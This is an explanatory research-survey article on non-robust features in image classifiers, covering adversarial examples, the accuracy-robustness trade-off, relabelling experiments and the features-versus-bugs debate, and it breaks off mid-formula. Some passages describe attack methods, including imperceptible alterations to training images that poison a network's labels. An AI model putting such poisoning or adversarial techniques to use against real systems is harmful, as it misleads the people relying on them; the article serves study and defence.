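# Non-robust features in deep networks and the failures they cause after deployment

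## What does it mean for a feature to be predictive but not robust?

A non-robust feature is a pattern in a machine-learning model's input that helps the model predict the right label on ordinary data, but that a very small change to the input can turn into evidence for a wrong label. The idea comes from research on deep neural networks, which pass an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a long sequence of numerical operations called layers and output a label such as "dog". Developers collect labelled examples rather than writing rules by hand, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels match those in the examples.

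Training searches for the network parameters θ that give the smallest mean loss over the training examples. The loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the network's output on the input x is from the correct label y. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the underlying aim as minimising E[L(θ, x, y)], where E is the average over the distribution D from which inputs and labels come. To check the result, developers usually split their data at random before training and measure accuracy on a part they kept back. This in-distribution test shows whether the network has merely memorised its training images, but not how well it performs on data from another source.

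A feature, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it, is any function f that turns an input into a real number. How furry a photograph looks is a feature, and so is the strength of a faint striping that no human eye would pick out. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a plain description of where a network keeps its features: the last layer but one delivers a list of numbers, the representation, and a final linear classifier chooses the label from that list. With two possible labels, +1 and −1, the last step is short enough to write out:

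C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

Each feature gets a weight w_f, and the label is +1 if the weighted sum plus a constant b comes out positive.

Once a network is in use, its inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. First, an attacker may alter an input slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Second, the data may come from a different source, which can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data the network learned from and the data it receives in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a shift in how common each label is from a shift in what the inputs with a given label look like. The first can occur when a clinic sees a larger share of sick patients than the hospital that supplied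 the training scans, and the second when the clinic uses a different scanner.

### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues take the two-label case and scale every feature to mean zero and variance one, so that sizes are comparable. A feature is useful if, for some ρ greater than 0,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so the expression measures how closely the two go together on average. (A feature that tends to have the opposite sign is useful as well, after multiplication by −1.) The second definition brings in an attacker who may add to each input any change δ from a permitted set Δ. A useful feature is robustly useful if, for some γ greater than 0,

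E[ inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach on each input separately, and the average is taken over these lowest values. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under attack its average drops below zero, so on average it correlates with the wrong label.

A feature is robust or non-robust only relative to the choice of Δ. The most common choice is an ℓ∞ limit, which allows any single number in the input to move by at most ε. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, use ε = 4/255, which lets each pixel's brightness change by up to four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The formulas do not include human perception, which matters only because researchers pick a Δ that people would overlook. An adversarial example does not have to work through a useful feature.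 Ilyas and colleagues left room for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the exceptions as a separate class, "adversarial bugs".

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that for a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the input's numbers, usefulness under attack (the second definition) equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times a factor. The factor measures how far the attacker can push the feature relative to how much it varies naturally. The features to worry about are therefore those that track the label but hardly vary in natural data, because even a tiny push is large compared with their normal range.

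Goh also found that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is somewhat wider than the idea it is meant to capture. A robust, useful feature mixed with a little of a useless, easily changed one can satisfy the definition, although its predictive part is not brittle. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their formulas allow this but replied that their experiments do not, since a network trained on their specially built datasets would have failed the ordinary test if it had learned only such mixtures.

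Usefulness is also an average, so a useful feature can still mislead a network on particular unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by comparing an ordinary network with one trained to resist small changes. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, as expected if non-robust features help. Only the resistant network was right on 2,140. Filtering out the finest detail led the ordinary network to label 31.8% of those 2,140 correctly. That figure needs caution because the images were selected so that the ordinary network scored zero, which meant any alteration could only raise its score, and because any two networks will disagree on some images. In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues grafted the fine detail of a misread image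 onto an image that both networks read correctly, and the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of random pairs. Whatever misled the network therefore depended on the rest of the picture and was not a texture that could be moved between images, which fits the definition of a feature as a function of the whole input.

### Non-robust features and shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data only because of how or where the data was collected. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position no longer correlated with shape, so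 it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Position is still robust to small pixel changes, because changing each pixel's brightness by a few steps cannot move a star to another part of the image.

Mouton and colleagues trained a network to name the organ in a CT slice, then mapped which pixels most affected its answer for a slice of a right kidney. The map looked almost like noise, and it changed markedly after a slight adversarial alteration that also made the answer wrong. For a network trained to resist such alterations, the map stayed on the kidney's anatomy. The first network's noise-like patterns predict the organ on held-out slices and, as far as anyone can tell, are not an artifact of how one hospital files its scans, but a slight adversarial alteration can disrupt them.

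A non-robust feature fails when a perturbation δ changes an input drawn from the same distribution D, whereas a shortcut fails when unperturbed inputs come from a new source, over which E[y · f(x)] is close to zero or negative. A feature can fail in one of these ways without failing in the other.

A photograph saved as a JPEG file carries faint traces of the compression settings and of the camera that took it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 image networks and found that such settings could be recovered from many of their representations far more often than by chance. To find out why, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and varied how closely each class was tied to one combination. As the tie grew stronger, the trained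 networks did better on test images with the same tie and worse on the original test images, noticeably so once the tie was strong. ImageNet already has a weak tie of this kind, measured at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tie was 0.067 in a larger version of the collection, and networks trained on that version were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

A compression trace is a shortcut, since it reflects how someone saved the file, and it is also too faint to see. Stojnić and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks on it, so we can only infer that it is non-robust in the strict sense, but an older result makes that inference fairly safe. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, added imperceptible, label-linked patterns to training images and found that networks relied on the patterns and neglected the real content. Replacing one class's pattern with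 another's takes a change of at most twice the pattern's size, so an attacker can reverse this planted shortcut with a very small change.

The term fragile feature covers both kinds and their overlap. The distinction matters in practice because fixing one kind may not fix the other. Mouton and colleagues found that networks trained to resist small alterations to medical images also performed better under blur, noise and similar corruption on four of five datasets. However, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that the same kind of training can make a network perform worse under distribution shift, and adds counterexamples with smaller limits on the alterations. Whether the training helps or hurts seems to depend on the data and on the size of the limit.

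### Why ordinary training treats all useful features alike

Ilyas and colleagues use the simplest possible loss to make the point:

loss = −E[ y · ( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ) ]

If training raises a feature's weight by a small amount, the loss falls by that amount times E[y · f(x)], the feature's usefulness. No other property of the feature affects this change. Training therefore favors two equally useful features equally, even if an attacker could reverse one with an invisible change and the other doesn't predict the label at another hospital. The losses developers use in practice are more complicated, but they too depend only on unaltered training inputs and their labels. People find it more natural to look at a dog's ears than at faint striping, but the loss doesn't include that preference.

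Adversarial training changes the quantity that training minimises. In the version of Mądry and colleagues the problem becomes

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes, the Δ of the earlier definition. The inner part is an attack: for the current network, find the change to x that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, on the altered input. In practice the two alternate. The procedure computes, for each pixel, in which direction a small change would raise the loss, takes a step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the limit and repeats this several times. Then it updates the parameters as if the altered image had been the training image all along. A feature that the attack can reverse no longer lowers the loss, so the network has no reason to keep its weight high.

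Two limits of the method follow from the formula. First, the inner search might miss the worst change, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the search is adequate. Second, the formula still averages over the training distribution and guards only against changes in S, so adversarial training would not stop a model from relying on the position of the stars and moons.

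### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

If non-robust features are useful, giving them up should reduce accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial classification task in which this loss can be calculated exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. As an illustration, we can set p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

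A single weak feature is nearly worthless. Its mean lies 0.03 to one side of zero while its values scatter with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean at 0.03 and shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d, or 0.01. The average now lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. (Tsipras and colleagues require η of at least 3/√d for the average to exceed 99%, and 0.03 is exactly that value.)

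An attacker can then change every number in the input by up to ε = 0.06. This is small compared with the natural variation in any one weak feature, and it cannot change the sign of x₁. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves their average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The sign of the average then matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The table gives these figures and each feature's usefulness, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, calculated for the same numbers.

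| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Correct on ordinary data | Correct after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature x₁ | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of all weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The average is the most useful feature in the table and the least robust. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyzes the same construction and shows that, in general, if the average is right with probability A on ordinary data, it is right with probability 1 − A after the shift, so any accuracy gained from the weak features on ordinary data lowers accuracy under attack by the same amount.

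One might hope to escape by using both sorts of feature together. The statistically best combination of x₁ with the average is right 99.95% of the time on ordinary data, and about 0.6% of the time after the shift. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer rule can escape either. Any classifier whose error on ordinary data is at most δ has, under this attack, an accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

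Here δ is an error rate, unrelated to the change δ in the earlier formulas. With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1% error has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

An input is conflicted if its strong feature points to one label and its weak features come from the distribution of the other. On ordinary data the weak features always come from the distribution of the true label, so conflict arises only when x₁ is wrong, in 5% of cases. A classifier that errs on no more than 1% of all inputs can err on no more than a fifth of the conflicted ones, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. The attacker's shift makes the weak features of a +1 input statistically identical to those of a −1 input. Conflict now arises whenever x₁ is right, in 95% of cases, and these inputs look exactly like the conflicted inputs in the ordinary data. The classifier therefore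 follows x₁ on at most a fifth of them, which means it gets at most 19% of all inputs right this way. In the other 5% of cases, all the features now point to the wrong label, so the classifier could be right only by going against all of them. Doing that would add errors on ordinary data, and for the same number of those errors it would gain much less accuracy under attack than following x₁ on conflicted inputs.

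The theorem holds for any classifier, for any p from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and for an attacker whose limit ε is at least 2η. In the example, ε is exactly 2η. The upper bound on accuracy under attack rises quickly as ordinary error increases, from 76% at 4% error to 95% at 5% error. The classifier that uses only x₁ reaches the 95% bound.

A ceiling on all classifiers does not determine which one training will find. Tsipras and colleagues prove which one it finds for the soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear method, under a slightly stronger condition. They need η to be at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 for 10,000 weak features, so the numbers above fall just short. They also need p to be no more than 0.975. Ordinary training then yields a classifier with over 99% accuracy on ordinary data and under 1% under attack, while adversarial training yields one with accuracy p in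 both settings. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η on average to the score for the correct class, but the attacker can subtract ε, which is at least 2η, so adversarial training sets all those weights to zero.

This conflict may not carry over to photographs or scans, because it is built into the model. The model's one robust feature is only 95% accurate, so no classifier can be both robust and very accurate. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that assumption. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a non-robust one. In that task, robustness would not reduce accuracy, and the only obstacle would be the training method. For real data, the conflict has to be measured. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, reports that the newest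 robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones did, but that a substantial gap remains.

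## How do we know that networks learn such features, and are they really in the data?

Tsipras and colleagues built non-robust features into their artificial task. Showing that photographs contain such features is harder, because nobody can list the features of a photograph or remove one at will. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the training images rather than the network. They trained new networks on the changed images in the ordinary way and inferred from the test scores which features the images contained. Most of this work used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck.

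A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. The experiments limit the attacker by ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the main limit of 0.5, a change spread evenly over the image can move each number by about 0.009, a little more than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

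The first experiment tried to strip the non-robust features out of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network and built a substitute x_r for each training photograph x. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps to solve

min over x_r of ‖ g(x_r) − g(x) ‖

where g(x) is the network's representation of x. They then gave the substitute the label of x.

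The random starting image is unrelated to that label, so any features the adjustment leaves unchanged are useless for prediction on average. The adjustment carries over the features that the adversarially trained network computes, which should be mostly robust. This reasoning assumes that the adjustment adds no other features, which later work gives reasons to doubt.

| Training images and method | Ordinary test | Attack, limit 0.25 | Attack, limit 0.5 |
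|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Under the smaller limit, a network trained normally on the original images keeps 4.5% accuracy, while one trained normally on the rebuilt images keeps 48.2%. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the 48.2% by no more than two points. The last row of the table is a control in which the images were rebuilt to match the representation of an ordinary network. The robustness disappeared, so rebuilding alone does not produce it.

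The same training procedure produced a fairly robust network once the images had changed, which is evidence against the idea that some standard part of the procedure always makes networks vulnerable. But adversarial training still did much better. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and natural images. Under the smaller limit, the new network kept 62.5% accuracy on rebuilt test images and about 48% on natural ones.

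### Images with labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, only non-robust features were useful for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary network and, for each training image, chose a wrong class as the target. They searched for a change within the 0.5 limit that made the network assign the image to the target class, then stored the altered image with the target as its label. To a person, an altered image of a cat still shows a cat, and its new label looks wrong.

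They made two versions of this training set. One used a random target class for each image. The other used the next class in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all dogs "frog". They then trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has unaltered photographs and correct labels.

Someone who learned the classes from the second version would call every cat a deer and score zero on the normal test. The network trained on it scored 43.7%, and the one trained with random targets scored 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, and training on the ordinary data gives 95.3%. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the second version gave 64.4% and random targets gave 87.9%, against 96.6% for ordinary data.

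In the second version, an image labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible content would call the cats in the test set deer. The image's only other link to "deer" is the small change, which the attack added because the first network responded to it. If the new network can recognise real deer after learning from such changes, then ordinary, unaltered photographs of deer must contain the same patterns.

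*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) considers the alternative, in which the first network, through an accident of training, gives a large weight to a feature that predicts nothing in natural photographs. An attack would exploit that feature, and a new network trained on the altered images would learn it too, but the feature would not help the new network classify normal test images. The experiment can therefore distinguish useful features from those the first network uses only by accident, at least for adversarial examples made in the standard way.

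Two checks support this reading. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues scored the 43.7% network against the shifted labels, where a cat counts as a deer, and it matched only 16.2% of them. When they made the altered images with an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Small changes can hardly alter an adversarially trained network's features, so the visible content was the best remaining way to predict the labels. The second check used CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. The scores there were 44% with fixed relabelling and 55% with random targets, so years of reuse of the original test set are unlikely to explain the results.

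The 43.7% does not measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from non-robust features. The new network learned from a set in which robust and non-robust features pointed to different labels, a conflict that an ordinary training set does not contain.

### Why one adversarial example fools several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture, trained on a different sample of data. This is what we would expect if the patterns are in the data, because networks that learn from the same kind of data would pick up many of the same patterns, and a change that reverses one of these would mislead all of them. It would be puzzling if each network had its own accidental weaknesses.

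Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation by training five architectures on the fixed-relabelling images, which they had made with a common network called ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. The explanation predicts this relation, though five data points are not many. A sixth point, from a different set of images that Preetum Nakkiran had built for the opposite purpose, later fitted the same trend.

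### Leakage, copying and bugs

Nakkiran's images appeared in a discussion in the online journal *Distill*, which published several comments on the experiments, with replies, in August 2019. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the version with random targets, arguing that a new network might be learning from faint traces of robust features.

Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack can move it by only 0.1, so the feature is clearly robust. When labels are assigned at random, half the cats count as dogs, and the feature no longer predicts the label. But the attack pushes the feature by 0.1 toward each image's new label, so its average agreement with the label, E[y · f(x)], rises from 0 to 0.1, and a network can learn from that. With fixed relabelling, all the cats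 count as dogs, and the same push only moves the agreement from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still points strongly away from the new label.

To measure the leak, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could calculate exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. It scored 23.5% on the normal test with random targets and 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, with fixed relabelling. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the figure for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak may matter more than his comparison suggests, and he adds that non-linear features might reveal more of it. The 63.3% is therefore weak evidence for non-robust features, and the main evidence is the 43.7%.

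In the same discussion, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might only be absorbing the first one's behaviour, as in distillation, where developers train one network to imitate another. His own experiments showed that networks can also learn something useful from images that an imperfect model has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying the first one's parameters, because the result holds across architectures. They said it could be copying the first one's features, but that this was what they had claimed, and that copied features would help on unaltered photographs only if they were predictive there. Their reply seems right. A comment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer also supports their claim, without relying on adversarial examples. They trained networks on only the finest detail in images, which looks meaningless to people, and the networks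 still learned to classify.

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that exploit one network and no others. For a target network f, an image x of class y and a wrong class t, his attack looks for the small change that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

The first term pushes f toward the wrong class, while the second keeps ten other networks f_i, with the same architecture but different random starting parameters, predicting the correct class. The attack fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as a standard attack. When Nakkiran tested the same images on a newly trained network, only 0.8% produced the intended wrong label, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

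He then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with these images. The new network scored 2.5% on the normal test, against 23.7% with the standard attack. It agreed with the shifted labels 75.9% of the time, which means it had learned from the visible content, as a person would. It learned nothing from these adversarial examples about the classes they imitated. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning flaws of one network that do not reflect a pattern in the data.

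Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from features, so removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that nothing could be learned from them. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

Their reply also cited the scores of 43.7% and 16.2% as a sign that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones, but this holds less generally. In Nakkiran's own run with the standard attack and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the order was reversed, with 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. With an ℓ2 limit, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%. Non-robust features were useful every time, but which features a network prefers seems to depend on the set-up.

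Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. His images were either all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

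Goh's complaint about the definition is harder to dismiss. He argues that the definition is vacuous because, by the formulas of Ilyas and colleagues, every data distribution has non-robust features. Take any robust feature f, and define a second function that equals f on all the images that occur in the data but takes the opposite sign on slightly altered copies. This function is as useful as f and is not robust, yet we learn nothing about the data from it. Engstrom and colleagues did not answer this directly. In their reply to Goh's other comment, on the mixed features described earlier, they said that the formulas were meant to describe and predict the experiments, and they left a precise definition to future research. Since the definition makes the existence of non-robust features trivial, the evidence that they exist in a meaningful sense has to come from the experiments.

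The relabelling result also suggests an attack on training data. By swapping the roles of the labels, Nakkiran inferred that an attacker who imperceptibly altered every training image, but left all the labels correct, could make the trained network give shifted labels about 43.7% of the time, such as "bird" for cats and "deer" for dogs.

### Features that are useful only for some kinds of training

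All the networks discussed so far learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are still useful to networks that learn their representation without labels. In this self-supervised training, the images themselves provide the correct answers to the training task. They used three such tasks: matching two altered copies of one picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the finished representation and tested it on normal images.

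They trained on two kinds of rebuilt images, one from an adversarially trained network and the other from an ordinary one, as in the last two rows of the table above. For each kind, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy after the same type of training on natural images, and called this ratio relative usefulness. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across ordinary labelled training and the three self-supervised methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

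Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not really useful and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training data so that a network will associate it with a label. The comparison goes too far, since a planted backdoor would not help a network classify untouched images and these features do. Some of the drop in accuracy is also to be expected, even if the predictive pattern does occur in natural photographs. In a non-robust image, that pattern is faint and the visible content comes from a random photograph. A self-supervised method is trained without labels, so little in its training favors the pattern over the visible content, and the linear classifier can only use what the representation contains.

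Their more lasting finding is that adversarial examples transferred easily between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same architecture. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simplified version of that attack lowered it to 33.2%, however, so the separation is not absolute. Still, which weaknesses two networks share depends on what they were trained to do as well as on their data.

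*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit in drone detection, a task with a single class of interest. The study made altered images with random labels for three small networks. For two of the networks, a new classifier learned the altered images almost perfectly, but for the third it did no better than chance on held-out altered images. However, the attacks could change each pixel by a quarter or half of the full brightness range, because smaller attacks had limited effect on the networks. Changes of that size are easy to see, so the study has little bearing on features that an imperceptible change can reverse.

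### Small parts of meaningful features

A non-robust feature that looks like noise may still be related to the object in the picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes two possibilities. The feature could be an artifact of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or it could respond to a small piece of something recognisable, such as the texture of a dog's nose. That texture predicts "dog" well, but a slight change can erase or imitate it.

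The researchers trained networks on the altered images with wrong labels, so that they would learn non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, accuracy should have been no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the networks trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23%. Those trained with fixed relabelling, which rules out the leak that Goh had found, scored between 11% and 14%. On the ImageNet subset, where chance is 11%, networks trained with fixed relabelling scored between 22% and 24%.

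The CIFAR-10 margin is small. The researchers argue that it understates the overlap, because after fixed relabelling the robust features in the test images push the network toward wrong answers, so without any overlap its accuracy should fall below chance. The argument is fair, and the ImageNet figures are more convincing on their own. Together, the two results suggest that many non-robust features are parts of meaningful ones, but they don't establish what proportion.

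The same work complicates the explanation of transfer. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from another ordinary network, and 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one. Adversarial examples made with slightly robust networks were also much better at making other networks predict a chosen wrong label. So the features that networks share most seem to be slightly robust, while the most brittle ones are more often specific to one network.

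### Telling features from bugs

If both features and bugs cause adversarial examples, the next step is to find out how common each is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, proposes a measure for this. Its basic assumption is that networks with the same architecture and training, but different random starting parameters, will learn the same predictive features and have different accidental flaws. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

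JSΔ = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / ρ

where F is the averaged output, x the original image and x′ the adversarial example. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The scale ρ is the average distance between two unaltered images from the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the other networks respond to the change as they would to a real change of class, so the attack has probably altered a feature of the data. A value near 0 means that only the attacked network has changed its answer, and the researchers call such a case an adversarial bug.

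Two tests of the idea used Nakkiran's attack to produce bugs on purpose. The first repeated the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on standard adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed relabelling, so the original finding held up, although the second figure is ten points lower than in 2019. Training on the bugs gave 11.3% and 7.8%, which is close to chance.

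The second check used augmentation, the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts that developers apply to training images so that a network learns to ignore them. A feature learned from such images should survive the same changes. After augmentation, 95.1% of the standard adversarial examples kept the wrong target label, but only 3.9% of the bugs did, and 85.7% of the bugs went back to the correct class. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, well above the level at which standard attacks rely almost entirely on features, so we can infer little about weaker attacks from the 95.1%.

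The next table shows how the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that are likely bugs (JSΔ below 0.10) changes with the strength of the attack. A dash means there is no figure for that strength.

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on "robust" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – | 40.3% |
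| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% | – |

The weakest attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit bugs, which require smaller changes than features do. Attacks tend to use features when larger changes are allowed, and by 8/255 nearly every successful attack does. After adversarial training, the shift from bugs to features happens at much larger changes.

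Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, whereas adversarial training changes the inputs. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs and raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the features was 0.38, the same as for ordinary training, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This is good evidence that the bugs and the easily altered features are separate weaknesses.

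The measure also helps explain a problem with the "robust" images of the first experiment. Li and colleagues had already found that ordinary training on such images gave only about 12% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Under their ℓ2 limit of 0.5, accuracy was about 19%, close to the 21.9% reported in 2019, so much of the drop comes from changing the kind of attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a starker gap at 8/255, where a network trained on the "robust" images kept 2.0% accuracy and an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

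Li and colleagues took this as a sign that robust features are not enough and that networks have some further weakness. If so, bugs should account for most of the successful attacks, but the last column of the table shows that at 8/255 they account for less than a tenth. The rest rely on features, so the "robust" images must still contain non-robust features that ordinary training can find. The researchers confirmed this by rebuilding the images again from the network that had learned from the "robust" set. The results looked like their random starting images, as they do when the source is an ordinary network. The overlap described in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* may explain why non-robust features remain. An image that contains a dog's whole face also contains the texture of its nose, and ordinary training can use either.

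The measure has its own weaknesses. The researchers say that features and bugs probably lie on a continuum, and that the method may not work where repeated training runs produce very different networks. All five networks also share the same architecture and training, so a flaw that this setup produces every time would look like a feature of the data. The relabelling check makes it unlikely that this happens often, because a shared flaw would not help a new network recognise unaltered photographs.

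### What survives

The central claim made in 2019 has held up. Ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that a very small change can reverse, and networks learn these patterns. The fixed-relabelling experiment is the best evidence, because leaked robust features would have lowered the score. A separate group has reproduced a weaker form of the effect, and Mouton and colleagues have also found such features in medical images.

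Evidence has not borne out two stronger claims that many readers took from the title of the original paper, that all adversarial examples come from features in the data and that non-robust features can be fully removed from it. Some adversarial examples are bugs of a single network, especially when the attack is very weak. Nobody has produced a training set so free of non-robust features that ordinary training on it matches adversarial training. This may be impossible if robust features are made up partly of non-robust ones, because any image that keeps the robust features will also keep some of the non-robust ones.

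The patterns are really in the data, but the data do not determine which of them a network will use. Networks trained on the same photographs for different purposes had largely different weaknesses, so no one could have told from the images alone which patterns a particular network relied on.

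## Why does training pick up fragile features?

The training loss does not measure how robust a feature is, but that alone does not explain why networks rely so heavily on fragile features, even when robust ones would work as well. Researchers have looked for explanations in the geometry of the data, in the optimization procedure, and in how networks pack many features into a layer of limited size.

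### The geometry of the data

Ilyas and colleagues studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Inputs with label y, which is +1 or −1, come from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix describes how widely the inputs scatter around their mean, and when it is diagonal it simply lists the variance along each axis. Training here means maximum likelihood, which picks the μ and Σ that make the data most probable. With enough data it finds the true values, and the classifier is then

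sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ divides the evidence along each axis by the variance along that axis. An axis along which the inputs vary little therefore gets a large weight. This is statistically correct, because even a small difference between the class means is easy to detect along it.

An attacker may now add any change δ to an input but pays a price of C times its squared length. (Ilyas and colleagues print the length without the square, but their formula only follows with it.) Their first theorem gives the loss that the best attack adds:

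added loss = tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

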